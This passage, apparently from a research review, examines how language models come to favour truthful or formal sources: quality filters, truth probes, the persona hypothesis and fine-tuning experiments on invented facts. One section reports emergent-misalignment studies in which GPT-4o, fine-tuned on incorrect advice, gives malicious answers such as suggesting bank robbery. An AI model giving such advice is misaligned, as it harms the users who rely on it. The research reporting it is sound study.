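| GPT-3 model, smallest to largest | Accuracy from 220 features | Accuracy of always guessing "untruthful" |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| Babbage | 71.9% | 73.9% |
| Curie | 78.7% | 76.4% |
| Davinci | 75.6% | 76.8% |

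The right-hand column uses all the answers, while the middle column uses only the fifth held back for testing, so differences of a point or two mean little. The classifier beat the constant guess on only one of the four models, by about two points.

Lee and colleagues then tested whether the classifier worked on other questions. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, a classifier trained on the same kind of question reached 72% accuracy. When they trained it on one set and tested it on the other, accuracy fell to between 23% and 27%, well below chance. A classifier that had mostly learned to repeat the most common label would score this low if most answers in one set were false and most in the other were true.

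The features associated with true answers also differed between the datasets. On TruthfulQA, true answers tended to have more varied adjectives, though the correlation was only 0.11. On OpenBookQA, numerals were the strongest sign of an untrue answer. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their data were small and unbalanced (810 questions from TruthfulQA and 500 from OpenBookQA) and that the classifier was often biased towards one label. They think more data might help it generalise. The experiment provides little evidence that true answers have a distinct style.

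### Why a useful cue stops working

A surface feature can be a useful cue for years and then stop being one, because sources can change how they write. Signalling theory, which Hahn applies to training data in *Synthetic signal identification in LLM datasets*, explains when this happens. A signal is reliable only if deceivers would lose more by faking it than they would gain. The classic example, from the economist Michael Spence, is a university degree. Employers can treat it as a sign of ability because it takes years and a lot of money to earn and is hard to fake for long.

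Suppose that polished, formal prose brings a website a benefit B in readers' trust. Writing that way costs a reliable site R and an unreliable site U. If each site does what pays, formal prose separates the two when

R < B < U

A medical journal already employs editors, so writing formally adds only a small cost, R. A site that invents health stories would have to hire editors, so its added cost, U, is larger. If a language model can rewrite any text in formal English for almost nothing, U falls below the benefit of formal writing, B, and both sites will write formally.

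Polished prose can become much weaker evidence of reliability when unreliable sites start to write better. Suppose that there are equally many reliable and unreliable sites, and that 90% of the reliable ones and 30% of the unreliable ones have polished prose. A polished site then has a 75% chance of being reliable (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3)). If 85% of unreliable sites become polished, that chance drops to 51%. Meanwhile, the chance that a badly written site is reliable rises from 12.5% (0.1 / (0.1 + 0.7)) to 40% (0.1 / (0.1 + 0.15)), so a reader who still rejects all badly written sites will be wrong about 40% of them.

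Experiments suggest that fake news detectors are vulnerable to changes in style. *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing* (Wu, Guo and Hooi, 2023) found that imitating other outlets' styles lowered detectors' scores by up to 38 points out of 100. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (Singh, Goyal and Sharma, 2026) reports that models judging news became less accurate but stayed just as confident when sensational or emotional rewriting changed an article's style but not its facts.

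Both experiments changed articles on purpose, so they don't measure how far formality and good spelling have already become less useful as signs of reliability on the open web. That depends on how many unreliable sites use language models and how many reliable ones do. Schuster and colleagues point out that once honest writers also use these tools, recognising machine-written text may not help readers decide whether to trust it.

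Cues that take a long time to build, such as the reputations that Heuer and Glassman considered hard to manipulate, should stay useful for longer. In a pilot study, Hahn looked for such a cue in the records of 144,065 Wikipedia editors, measuring the mood, reading difficulty and use of "I" in their comments on articles' discussion pages. Comments about articles that Wikipedia had recognised for their quality were mostly neutral or slightly negative, while comments about other articles were more often extreme, especially very positive. Hahn argues that a long history of such comments would be hard to fake. But a language model can write a calm, complex comment as easily as an angry one, so the only remaining difficulty is the time needed to build up the history. Hahn also didn't check whether the articles' claims were true.

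### How a quality filter works

Much of the web is advertising, computer code, duplicated legal notices and other text that developers don't want a model to learn from. A typical quality filter removes it in four steps:

1. The developers collect positive examples, which are documents they consider good, and a comparison set of ordinary web pages.
2. They train a classifier to tell the two sets apart.
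3. The classifier gives every page on offer a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how much it resembles the positive examples.
4. The developers set a threshold and discard most or all of the pages below it.

The filter that OpenAI used for GPT-3 is an early and influential example. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt it from OpenAI's description. Their positive examples came in equal parts from Wikipedia, a collection of books, and OpenWebText, which consists of pages that Reddit users had linked to in popular posts. The comparison set was a random sample of Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. The classifier counts words and short phrases in a document, multiplies each count x by a learned weight w, and turns the total into a score:

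score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Here b is a constant that the classifier also learns. Suppose b is 0, the phrase "according to" has a weight of 1.2 and the word "lol" has one of −2. A page that contains "according to" twice has a total of 2.4 and scores 0.92. A page that contains each expression once has a total of −0.8 and scores 0.31. With a threshold of 0.5, the developers would keep the first page and discard the second.

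This calculation does not compare claims with evidence. If someone changed the death toll in a history article from 3,000 to 30,000, the score would change only by the difference between the weights of those two numbers. The rebuilt filter is meant to recognise text that resembles Wikipedia, books and popular links, and it did this well, identifying which set a new document came from with about 92% accuracy.

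Later filters follow the same steps with different examples. For FineWeb-Edu, a web corpus that Hugging Face released in 2024, a language model rated several hundred thousand pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. A smaller classifier learned to predict these ratings, and the developers kept pages that scored at least 3. The filter for DCLM, another 2024 corpus, learned from answers written for training AI assistants and well-liked posts from a Reddit forum that explains things in simple terms, and its developers kept roughly the top tenth of pages. Pages with educational value may well be more accurate than average, but a clear lesson on a false theory could also score highly.

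### What the GPT-3 filter rewards

Gururangan and colleagues tested whether their rebuilt filter gave higher scores to accurate news. They ran it on about 9,900 articles from outlets rated high for factual reporting and 7,700 from outlets rated low, and found no significant difference between the two sets of scores (p = 0.085).

Because the sample was large, the non-significant result is unlikely to hide a large difference. If the test used all the articles, a p-value of 0.085 means that at any threshold the developers could have set, the shares of articles passing from reliable and unreliable outlets would have differed by at most about two percentage points.

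The ratings again applied to outlets rather than articles, and the test covered only popular news sites. The filter might still make a corpus more accurate overall by removing spam and scams, which the comparison didn't include. But it would do little to solve the harder problem of separating a careful newspaper from a careless one written in the same style.

Topic, length and pronouns also made a large difference to a text's score. Gururangan and colleagues applied the filter to articles from American high-school newspapers, which generally scored below professional news. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, after the researchers accounted for length and pronouns. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 5. An accurate first-person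 restaurant review would therefore tend to score well below an error-filled essay on the election.

Across 968 schools, the filter also gave higher scores to newspapers from larger schools and from schools in wealthier, more urban or better-educated areas. Each effect was modest. For example, doubling local home values raised a newspaper's average score by 1 point, and newspapers in an entirely rural county scored about 7 points below those in an entirely urban one when other factors were equal. All the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. These scores don't establish exactly how much rural writing GPT-3's developers discarded, but such a filter will tend to remove a larger share of rural writing than of urban writing, whether or not the writing is true.

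The filter's scores did not match other judgments of good writing either. In 12,100 essays from an English test for non-native speakers, the scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' grades. The essay question affected the scores far more. Essays about whether advertisements make products seem better than they are scored almost 70 points higher than essays about travelling in groups, which tend to include personal stories. Among books that had won a Pulitzer Prize, the filter gave higher scores to non-fiction and novels than to poetry and plays.

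### Filtering for performance or for truth

A developer could reply to this criticism that "quality" here means usefulness for training, which developers can measure by training models on differently filtered text and comparing their benchmark scores. DCLM chose its filter this way. On that view, a filter that ignores the difference between two newspapers has not failed, because nobody designed it to find the more accurate one.

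The reply fairly describes what developers intended, but it doesn't justify using a filter's score as evidence that a document is reliable. The word "quality" encourages that mistake. Filters built from positive examples also don't always improve performance. Gururangan and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Leo Gao, which found that aggressive filtering with a GPT-3-style classifier made models worse at later tasks.

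Developers who wanted to select for factual accuracy could keep the four steps but use true documents as positive examples and false ones as negatives. Research on detectors suggests that a filter trained on labels from ratings of outlets would probably learn the habits of familiar outlets and do worse on new ones, as the model tested by Verhoeven and colleagues did. If people labelled individual statements instead, a classifier that saw only the wording would face the same task as Grover, which struggled to separate true answers from false ones in the same style.

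A more direct filter would have to use information from outside the document, as Google's Knowledge-Based Trust method does. That takes much more effort than counting words and works only where several sources cover the same facts, and copied claims could still distort the results.

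## How models learn to group truthful sources together

The text used to train language models is not labelled as true or false, and the filters that select it mostly don't check for truth. Yet researchers have repeatedly found that a linear probe can separate many true statements from false ones. Such a general distinction would not obviously help a model that only learned the most common answer to each question. Joshi and colleagues' explanation, the persona hypothesis, is that models learn to recognise groups of sources that tend to be truthful.

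### From personas to text

The hypothesis treats a corpus as the product of two steps. Joshi and colleagues follow Andreas in calling a source an "agent":

1. A persona, meaning a kind of source, produces agents: agent ~ p(agent | persona).
2. Each agent produces text: text ~ p(text | agent).

An agent has beliefs and a writing style, and agents from the same persona resemble each other. The *New York Times* and the BBC, for instance, share many beliefs and write in similar ways. A model has access only to the text. According to the persona hypothesis, it infers a persona from the text so far and continues as that persona would. It can infer a truthful persona only if truthful agents' writings have something in common.

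Shared features matter because no source covers every subject. A medical journal and a history journal may make no claims about the same facts, so a model can't link them by checking whether they agree. It could link them if both use formal language or rely on the same background facts. Otherwise, the model could learn that each journal is right about its own subject, but it would have no reason to expect a new source that resembles the medical journal to be right about history.

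Suppose half of all sources belong to a truthful persona and are right 90% of the time on every subject, while the other half are right 10% of the time. A new website makes one true claim about medicine. The probability that it belongs to the truthful persona rises from 50% to 90%, so its next claim, about history, has an 82% chance of being true (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If accuracy on medicine were unrelated to accuracy on history, that chance would still be 50%.

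### Predicting truthfulness from the question alone

If a model infers a persona before it answers, a probe should predict from the question whether the answer will be true. Joshi and colleagues tested this with TruthfulQA questions on Alpaca, an instruction-following model that Stanford researchers released in 2023. They recorded the activations for each token of a question at every layer, let Alpaca answer, and had another model judge the answer. They trained the probes on half of the questions and tested them on the other half, repeating this for 20 random splits.

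The best probe, at layer 17, had a weighted F1 score of about 65%. F1 combines precision and recall, and the weighted version averages the scores for truthful and untruthful answers, weighted by how common each is. Probes on the fixed instruction before the question did no better than chance. Scores rose towards the end of the question, and probing the finished answer improved them only slightly.

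Most of Alpaca's answers were untruthful, so a constant guess is again a useful comparison. If 61% of the answers were untruthful, as in the fine-tuning test described below, always guessing "untruthful" would have a weighted F1 of about 46% and an accuracy of 61%. The probe's accuracy was about 70% at best, so it had found some real information, but not a lot.

The probe beat chance in five of the six largest question categories, so it was using more than the topic. Joshi and colleagues think it probably detected the question's style or a false presupposition. For example, a question about why a certain blood type makes people outgoing falsely assumes that it does, and a model that accepts the assumption will answer wrongly. A probe could predict many errors by detecting such questions, without any information about sources.

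The probe might also have detected whether Alpaca was likely to know the answer. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, ran a similar test on six newer models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They trained probes on general trivia questions and tested them on other subjects. For comparison, they trained other predictors on a numerical summary of the question's text, without access to the model's activations. The table shows results for the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B. Each score is the chance that the method ranks a question the model gets right above one it gets wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

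| Questions | Probe on the model's activations | Predictor using only the question's text |
|---|---|---|
| General trivia (as in training) | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.50 | 0.57 |

On the familiar trivia, the text-only predictor did slightly better than the probe for all five of the other models. The probe outperformed the predictor when the subject changed, which suggests that it detected more than the wording of trivia questions. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues interpret this signal as confidence. When a model answered "I don't know", the probe had usually given the question a very low score. One model's highest-scoring correct answers included the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein.

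These questions have little to do with popular misconceptions, so a probe could predict a model's errors on them even if the model had no truthful and untruthful personas. That weakens the Alpaca result as evidence for the hypothesis. Simple features of the prompt can also predict success. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe scored 0.88 on the same scale when predicting whether a model's program would work, but prompt length alone scored 0.66. Joshi and colleagues checked the effect of topic but don't report a comparison with prompt length.

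### Fine-tuning on unrelated facts

In their second experiment, Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the remaining 164. The facts in the training questions were unrelated to those in the test questions. For example, learning that blood type has no influence on personality doesn't help anyone learn that a single day's weather is weak evidence about the climate. They also fine-tuned Alpaca on false answers and, as controls, on two ordinary question sets, TriviaQA (trivia questions) and MS MARCO (questions people typed into a search engine). They ran a further test on 83 questions from the misconceptions section of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models.

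| Fine-tuning data | Truthful on TruthfulQA (judged by a model) | Truthful on TruthfulQA (judged by people) | Truthful on BIG-bench misconceptions (judged by people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 32% | 54% |
| True answers from TruthfulQA | 74% | 58% | 59% |
| False answers from TruthfulQA | 10% | 7% | 31% |
| TriviaQA | 24% | 15% | 45% |
| MS MARCO | 38% | 21% | 49% |

Fine-tuning on true answers nearly doubled Alpaca's truthfulness on unrelated TruthfulQA questions. The controls didn't help, so general practice at answering questions doesn't explain the gain. The gain also appeared when Joshi and colleagues left whole categories, such as conspiracies and superstitions, out of training, and training on a fifth of the dataset worked as well as training on four-fifths. They conclude that Alpaca had already learned a truthful persona and that fine-tuning mostly made it use that persona.

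Another explanation fits most of these results. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that many TruthfulQA questions contain false premises and that "no" is often the correct answer. A model could learn from a few examples to reject a question's premise, and this would work in every category. It would not learn to do this from TriviaQA or MS MARCO, because their questions rarely contain false premises.

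The BIG-bench test was meant to rule out tricks specific to TruthfulQA. Fine-tuning on true answers raised truthfulness on this test by only 5 points, and each score had a margin of error of more than 10 points. With 83 questions, the test was too small to either establish or rule out a moderate gain. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered truthfulness by 23 points, which is too large a drop to attribute to chance. So the experiment gives better evidence that Alpaca could generalise from false answers than from true ones.

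### Personas in newer models

Later work on fine-tuning has also found stronger evidence for bad personas than for good ones. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on incorrect advice in one field at a time, such as health, law or car maintenance. The models also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. One trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Fine-tuning on correct advice in the same fields had no such effect.

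To find out what had changed, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's activations into many features. They trained it on some of GPT-4o's pretraining data, then looked for features that became more active after the incorrect advice. Strengthening one, which they call a "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the altered models behave better. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that in another model, Qwen2.5-14B, blocking a small set of persona-related directions during fine-tuning lowered the rate of such answers from 27.7% to zero. These directions were present before fine-tuning.

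These results support the idea that pretraining gives a model personas that a narrow set of examples can activate. But the researchers measured malice, not factual accuracy, and the personas don't look like groups of unreliable sources. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text that activated similar features and mostly found stories about villains, domination and harmful characters. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make models malicious, but fine-tuning on machine-written questions and answers based on them did.

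The personas aren't always coherent either. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned a model on six kinds of harmful data. Some of the resulting models described themselves as misaligned, but others gave harmful answers while identifying as well-behaved AI systems.

### Agents that disagree about arithmetic

The original corpora are too large and varied for these experiments to show which of their features created the personas. Joshi and colleagues therefore built a tiny corpus of equations in which they controlled what every source, or agent, believed. They invented operators, gave each one two possible meanings, and chose one meaning at random to count as true. If the true meaning of an operator is addition and the false one is subtraction, "3 op 2 = 5" is true and "3 op 2 = 1" is false. Each line of the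 corpus names an agent and gives one of its equations.

The researchers trained small models on two versions of this corpus. In one, agents A and B were truthful about all four operators and C about none. In the other, each of the three was truthful about two operators, with little overlap. Both versions also included agents whose equations covered only the first three operators, and the researchers tested what the models predicted for these agents on the fourth. The table shows an example of this kind of arrangement. T means that an agent uses the true meaning at least 80% of the time, and F means that it does so at most 20% of the time.

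| Agent | With a truthful cluster (operators 1, 2, 3, 4) | Without one (operators 1, 2, 3, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| A | T, T, T, T | T, T, F, F |
| B | T, T, T, T | F, F, T, T |
| C | F, F, F, F | T, F, F, T |
| G (new) | T, T, T, ? | T, T, T, ? |

With the cluster, G resembles A and B, and the models correctly predicted that it would be truthful about the fourth operator. They also predicted that an agent with three false meanings would use the false meaning of the fourth. Without the cluster, the predictions varied widely between runs, and the models tended to give G the false meaning. This may be because G's closest match in the table is A, which agrees with it on two operators but is wrong about the fourth. Models in both conditions had seen agents use the true meaning of every operator, but only those trained with the cluster had seen a group of agents that linked the true meanings together.

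Probes gave a similar result. When Joshi and colleagues trained them on half of the operators and tested them on the other half, the probes predicted truthful answers better if the corpus contained a truthful cluster. Other probes suggested that the model computes both answers before it outputs one. When the model was about to complete an equation by G, one probe recovered the true answer every time and another recovered the false answer 79% of the time, compared with 46% and 24% for answers to an unrelated operation. If large models work the same way, fine-tuning might only need to change which answer they output, which would explain why so few examples were enough for Alpaca.

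Since the researchers decided at random which meaning was true, the only sign of truth in the equations is who uses which meaning. Swapping the labels would turn A and B into an untruthful cluster without changing any equations, and a model would learn to recognise it just as easily. The experiment therefore explains how a model could tell two groups of sources apart, but not why it would follow the truthful group when a user hasn't named a source.

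The corpus labels each equation with its agent, but a model trained on web text often has to infer the source. The truthful agents in the corpus are also right about nearly everything, while the CDC's website can be right about COVID vaccines and wrong about autism. A model that relied on the cluster of truthful sources would treat both pages as reliable.

### Why tracking truth lowers the loss

The model can use the agents' names in that corpus to identify the source. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model could learn to distinguish true statements from false ones without any cue from names or style. They start from the "truth co-occurrence hypothesis" that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a writer who calls the moon landing a hoax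 is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. A model that detects the first falsehood can better predict the second.

As evidence, Ravfogel and colleagues used a collection of 2,913 articles in which annotators had labelled about 71,000 mentions of events as certainly true or certainly false. Only 2.09% were certainly false. If the false mentions were scattered at random, two mentions from the same article would both be false about 0.044% of the time. The actual figure was 0.09%, about twice as high.

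This is weaker evidence than it seems, because in labelling schemes of this kind "certainly false" means that the article presents an event as not having happened. If an article correctly reports that a ship did not sink, the sinking is labelled "certainly false". The result shows that denied events cluster together, but it may be little evidence that false statements do.

Their toy model shows what would follow if the hypothesis were true. Each training example has four parts, such as "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". In a share ρ of the examples, both answers are correct. In the rest, the corpus generator picks both at random from a large number A of possible answers. Suppose a model has memorised all the correct answers and has to predict the second one:

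- If it knows that the example is true, it can predict the answer perfectly, with a loss of 0. If it knows that the example is false, it can only guess, with a loss of ln A. Its average loss is (1 − ρ) ln A.
- If it ignores whether the first answer was correct, it has to give the memorised answer a probability of about ρ every time. When A is large, this adds −ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ) to its average loss.

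The second amount is how much the model can lower its loss by keeping track of which examples are true. It is highest, at 0.69, when 50% of examples are true, and falls to about 0.50 at 80% and 0.06 at 99%. Even at 99%, the model can still lower its loss slightly by learning the distinction.

The model can do this with one layer. After reading "capital of France", it retrieves the memorised answer, Paris, and subtracts the answer that actually appears. The two cancel out if that answer is also Paris, but if it is Rome, both remain and increase the geometric length of the list of activations. A normalisation step then rescales every list to the same length, so the other numbers shrink more after a false answer. In a simple case where all the weights are 1, the squared length is 2 after a true answer and 6 after a false one. A number that was 1 in both cases becomes 0.71 (1/√2) after the true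 answer and 0.41 (1/√6) after the false one, so a threshold between these values separates true answers from false ones. The same rescaling makes the model more confident in its memorised answers after a true statement.

Training went through two phases. With 99% true examples, the model memorised the answers within about 1,000 batches of 128 examples, and at first predicted them confidently even after a false statement. The separation of true from false appeared suddenly after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, and at around the same time the model became less confident after false statements. With 99.9% true examples the separation took longer to appear, and with 100% it never did. A lack of falsehoods can't fully explain this, because the separation did appear with 100% true examples in a simpler version of the model, which always gave equal weight to every part of the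 example it had read so far. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that a model that can adjust these weights learns to ignore the first statement when every example is true.

Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for these patterns in pretrained models. They gave Llama 3 8B sentences about which language a person speaks, each preceded by two true or two false sentences of the same kind. The false sentences made the correct answer about 4.5 times less likely. Shifting the model's activations towards the average for true sentences made the correct answer more likely again. This fits the hypothesis, but the model may have been continuing a pattern of wrong answers in the prompt, regardless of what it had learned about truth in pretraining.

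They also examined saved versions of Pythia-6.9B, an open model, from different points in its training. In this test, the model had to complete a statement that followed several true or several false ones. The last column uses the same scale as the table of question-only probes, where 0.5 is chance.

| Training step | Correct answers memorised | How well a probe separates true from false contexts |
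|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

Memorisation again rose quickly and then slowed, but the two phases overlapped, perhaps because training kept introducing new facts. The researchers found no sign that normalisation caused the separation in Pythia. They present their mechanism as one way a model could learn to separate true from false statements, and others are likely in a model with many layers.

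### One truth direction or several

A model with a single truthful persona should represent truth in a way that works on every subject. Researchers train a linear probe to separate true statements from false ones, and call the weights it learns a "truth direction". They then test whether a direction learned from one kind of statement also works for others.

Some apparent truth directions track surface features. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." In the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the probes classified almost all statements of this form correctly, but got almost all statements containing "not" wrong. Probes trained the same way in the middle layers worked on both, but became less reliable when a statement required several steps of counting or arithmetic.

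Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tried a wider range of statements with Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on one of five kinds of statement (definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction or ethics) worked well on the other four, but did little better than chance when the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. A probe trained on all the kinds together worked on all of them, so a general direction exists, even though training on one kind often fails to find it.

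Finding a general truth direction doesn't mean that it controls the model's answers. In a smaller Llama model, Ying and colleagues shifted the activations along different truth directions and measured the effect on factual questions. Directions specific to one kind of statement made correct answers about 5% more likely relative to incorrect ones, on average. The general direction made them about 7% less likely, perhaps partly because it mixed factual truth with agreeing with users. Ravfogel and colleagues improved answers by shifting activations, but they used a direction learned from the same kind of fact they tested.

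The success with fiction suggests that these probes may detect whether a statement matches what texts say. "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" counts as true in this test because it matches the novel, although no such event took place. In Ravfogel and colleagues' toy model, the true answer is likewise the one that appears most often with its subject. If most of the corpus gave Lyon as the capital of France, the model would memorise Lyon and represent Paris as false.

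## How a writing style or a source name comes to be trusted in training

If two web pages disagree about an obscure person whom no other page mentions, the corpus has no majority answer for a model to memorise. The model might then learn more from the page whose style or address resembles text that has been useful before. When researchers say a model "trusts" a source, they mean roughly that training on that source's text changes the model's answers more than training on similar text from elsewhere.

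Researchers mostly study this by fine-tuning models on invented facts. A model can't have learned these facts in pretraining, so if it favours one version of a fact over another, the reason must be how the texts present each version.

### Two versions of the same life

In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and gave each a birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject and employer. They then made up a second, contradictory set of facts for the same people. They used GPT-4 to write 50 biography templates in each of several styles, including newspaper, scientific report, social media and novel.

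To compare two styles, the researchers used ten biographies of each person, five in one style with one set of facts and five in the other style with another. In their examples, the newspaper version has Olivia Hamilton born in Nanjing in 2012, while the novel version begins "Once upon a time" and has her born in Paris in 1803. They fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA-2-7B on these biographies for five epochs (passes through the data).

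They then gave the model pairs of short statements, one for each version of a fact, and compared the probabilities it assigned. The preference score for style A over style B is the share of pairs in which the style-A version was more probable:

Pr(A, B) = pairs in which the model gives A's version the higher probability ÷ all pairs

A score of 50% means no preference. The score measures how often A's version wins but not by how much, so 64 narrow wins out of 100 give the same score as 64 decisive ones.

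| Comparison (score is for the first) | Birth date | Average of the other four facts | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper or novel | 80.1% | 59.9% | 63.9% |
| Scientific report or novel | 75.5% | 58.4% | 61.8% |
| Newspaper or social media | 77.6% | 56.5% | 60.7% |
| Scientific report or social media | 76.0% | 55.0% | 59.1% |
| Newspaper or scientific report | 48.3% | 50.9% | 50.3% |
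| Social media or novel | 52.9% | 49.5% | 50.2% |
| Good or poor spelling | 74.5% | 55.7% | 59.5% |

The model favoured both formal styles over both informal ones, but had almost no preference within either pair. It also favoured correctly spelled biographies over those with errors such as "hiyer edukashun". Much of each effect came from birth dates. On degree subjects, the model showed no preference for correct spelling (48.1%).

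The newspaper biographies might have won because their style was closer to that of the plain test statements. Li and colleagues checked this by rewriting the test statements in the style of a novel. The newspaper version still won 64.8% of the time, but the largest gap was now for degree subjects (83.5%), and the score for birth dates fell to 57.0%. The scores for particular facts therefore depend heavily on the wording of the test statements.

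Style also affected learning when there was no conflict. The researchers trained the model on one style at a time and gave it multiple-choice questions about the people. It learned faster from newspaper and scientific biographies than from informal ones and ended with higher accuracy.

The preference appeared in more than one model and language. Pythia-6.9B favoured newspapers over social media 77.3% of the time, but good spelling over poor only 53.3% of the time. Two Chinese models, tested on translated biographies, favoured newspapers 57.2% and 60.1% of the time, and both favoured good spelling 58.8% of the time. Larger Pythia models favoured newspapers more strongly than smaller ones.

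### Agreement as the source of the preference

To explain why a model would learn more from formal text, Li and colleagues propose that a style gains trust when texts in that style agree with the rest of the corpus. Newspapers and scientific reports often repeat facts that appear elsewhere, while a novel describes people and events that other texts leave out or even contradict. A model could learn this pattern in pretraining and later use a new text's style to judge whether its claims are worth learning. This resembles the truthful persona that Joshi and colleagues proposed, except that the favoured texts share agreement with the corpus, which may or may not reflect truth.

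To test the idea, the researchers needed cues that the model had never seen, so they invented two sets of newspaper names, A and B. They divided the fictional people into two groups:

1. For each person in the evidence group, one biography began "According to" and a newspaper from set A, and a conflicting one began with a newspaper from set B. The training data also included neutral biographies that named no source. Some of these matched A's version and the others matched B's.
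2. For each person in the test group, there were only the two conflicting biographies, one from each set of newspapers.

At a ratio of 9:1, nine neutral biographies of each person in the evidence group agreed with newspaper A and one agreed with newspaper B. The two versions of a test person's life each appeared once, so the model couldn't choose between them by counting. It could only apply what it had learned about the newspapers from other people's biographies.

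When the neutral biographies were split 5:5, the preference score for the test group was close to 50%. As the split moved towards 9:1, the score rose for all five kinds of fact. At 9:1, the preference grew as training continued and levelled off at about the tenth epoch, so the model needed many repetitions to learn which newspapers the other texts supported.

The model also developed a preference when the cue was a number instead of a name. In this version, every biography cited the same invented publication, *Global News*, with volume numbers below 1,000 in set A and higher ones in set B, so the model had to learn a numerical boundary to tell the sets apart.

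Li and colleagues then tried to change the model's existing preference for newspapers over novels. The preference disappeared when neutral biographies supported the newspaper and novel versions equally, and it reversed when they supported the novel versions by nine to one. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that newspaper templates are just easier to learn from because they state facts more directly. That advantage should have remained whatever the neutral biographies said about other people.

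None of these people exist, so neither version of their lives is true, and the model could only learn which newspapers agreed with the other text.

The experiments show that agreement can create or reverse a preference during fine-tuning, but they don't establish that agreement caused the original preference for formal text. Testing the same idea in pretraining would require controlling a vast corpus, which the researchers say was too expensive.

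### Choosing between two news outlets

The preference score compares probabilities, so it doesn't show how a model would answer a question. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) examined a model's answers in a similar experiment, reported in *Taken out of context*. They fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 fictional chatbots. Two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, described each chatbot differently.

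For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included descriptions without a source, each matching one of the two outlets. The researchers defined an outlet's reliability as the share of these descriptions that it matched. For the other 20 chatbots, the data contained only the two outlets' conflicting descriptions. The researchers then asked the model what each of those 20 chatbots does.

| Reliability of TechNews | Reliability of BusinessNews | Answers that matched TechNews |
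|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 98% |
| 90% | 10% | 100% |
| 75% | 25% | 92% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% |

In the third row, the model followed TechNews much more often than TechNews had been right. This is sensible if the outlet's record continues. If TechNews is right 75% of the time, someone who always followed it would be right 75% of the time, while someone who followed it for 75% of the chatbots and BusinessNews for the rest would be right only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). But always following one outlet also means adopting all its mistakes.

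The 60% in the last row should be close to 50%, because neither outlet had the better record. It is based on only about 100 answers (20 chatbots and five repeats of the experiment), so chance could explain the difference. The model might also have slightly favoured the name "TechNews" for descriptions of chatbots.

As in the biography experiments, "reliable" here means that other training text agreed with the outlet. The test was also easy in one respect, since the model only had to recall a description. When Berglund and colleagues asked models to behave like the chatbot as the more reliable outlet described it, the early results were inconclusive.

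### Random tags and later learning

In both of these experiments, the model learned about the sources' records and the disputed facts in the same training run. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) separated the two to test whether a source's past record changes how a model later learns from that source.

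They used 4,000 famous people and Pythia-2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion parameters. The experiment had two stages:

1. The researchers replaced the people's names with random aliases, such as "xyz". They wrote definitions that linked aliases to names, each beginning with one of two tags. The tags were random strings of six characters, so a definition might read "qwerty xyz Cleopatra".
2. They also wrote questions and answers about the aliases. After definitions with the reliable tag, the answers fitted the named person. If the definition linked "xyz" to Cleopatra, for example, the answer to what xyz did was "Queen". After definitions with the unreliable tag, the answers contradicted the definition. An alias supposedly meaning Socrates might belong to someone who had lived in the UK.
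3. They fine-tuned the model on these definitions, questions and answers as separate documents. This was the first stage.
4. In the second stage, they fine-tuned the model on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag. They gave it no questions or answers about these aliases.
5. Finally, they asked the model about the new aliases.

Based on the researchers' proportions, each tag introduced about 1,000 people in the first stage and 320 in the second. All the new definitions counted as correct in the final test, and nothing in the second-stage data suggested that either tag was better. Still, the model was more accurate on questions about aliases introduced by the reliable tag.

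Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe this as the model "internalising" those definitions more, meaning it treats them as true when it answers related questions. They call the change in learning "implicit meta-learning" because the model learned something about how to learn, even though nobody designed the training to teach that.

The effect was small but statistically significant over 20 runs, each with new aliases, tags and groups of people. The tag affected how much the model used the definitions when answering questions. It didn't affect how well the model memorised them, since the training loss was almost the same for both tags.

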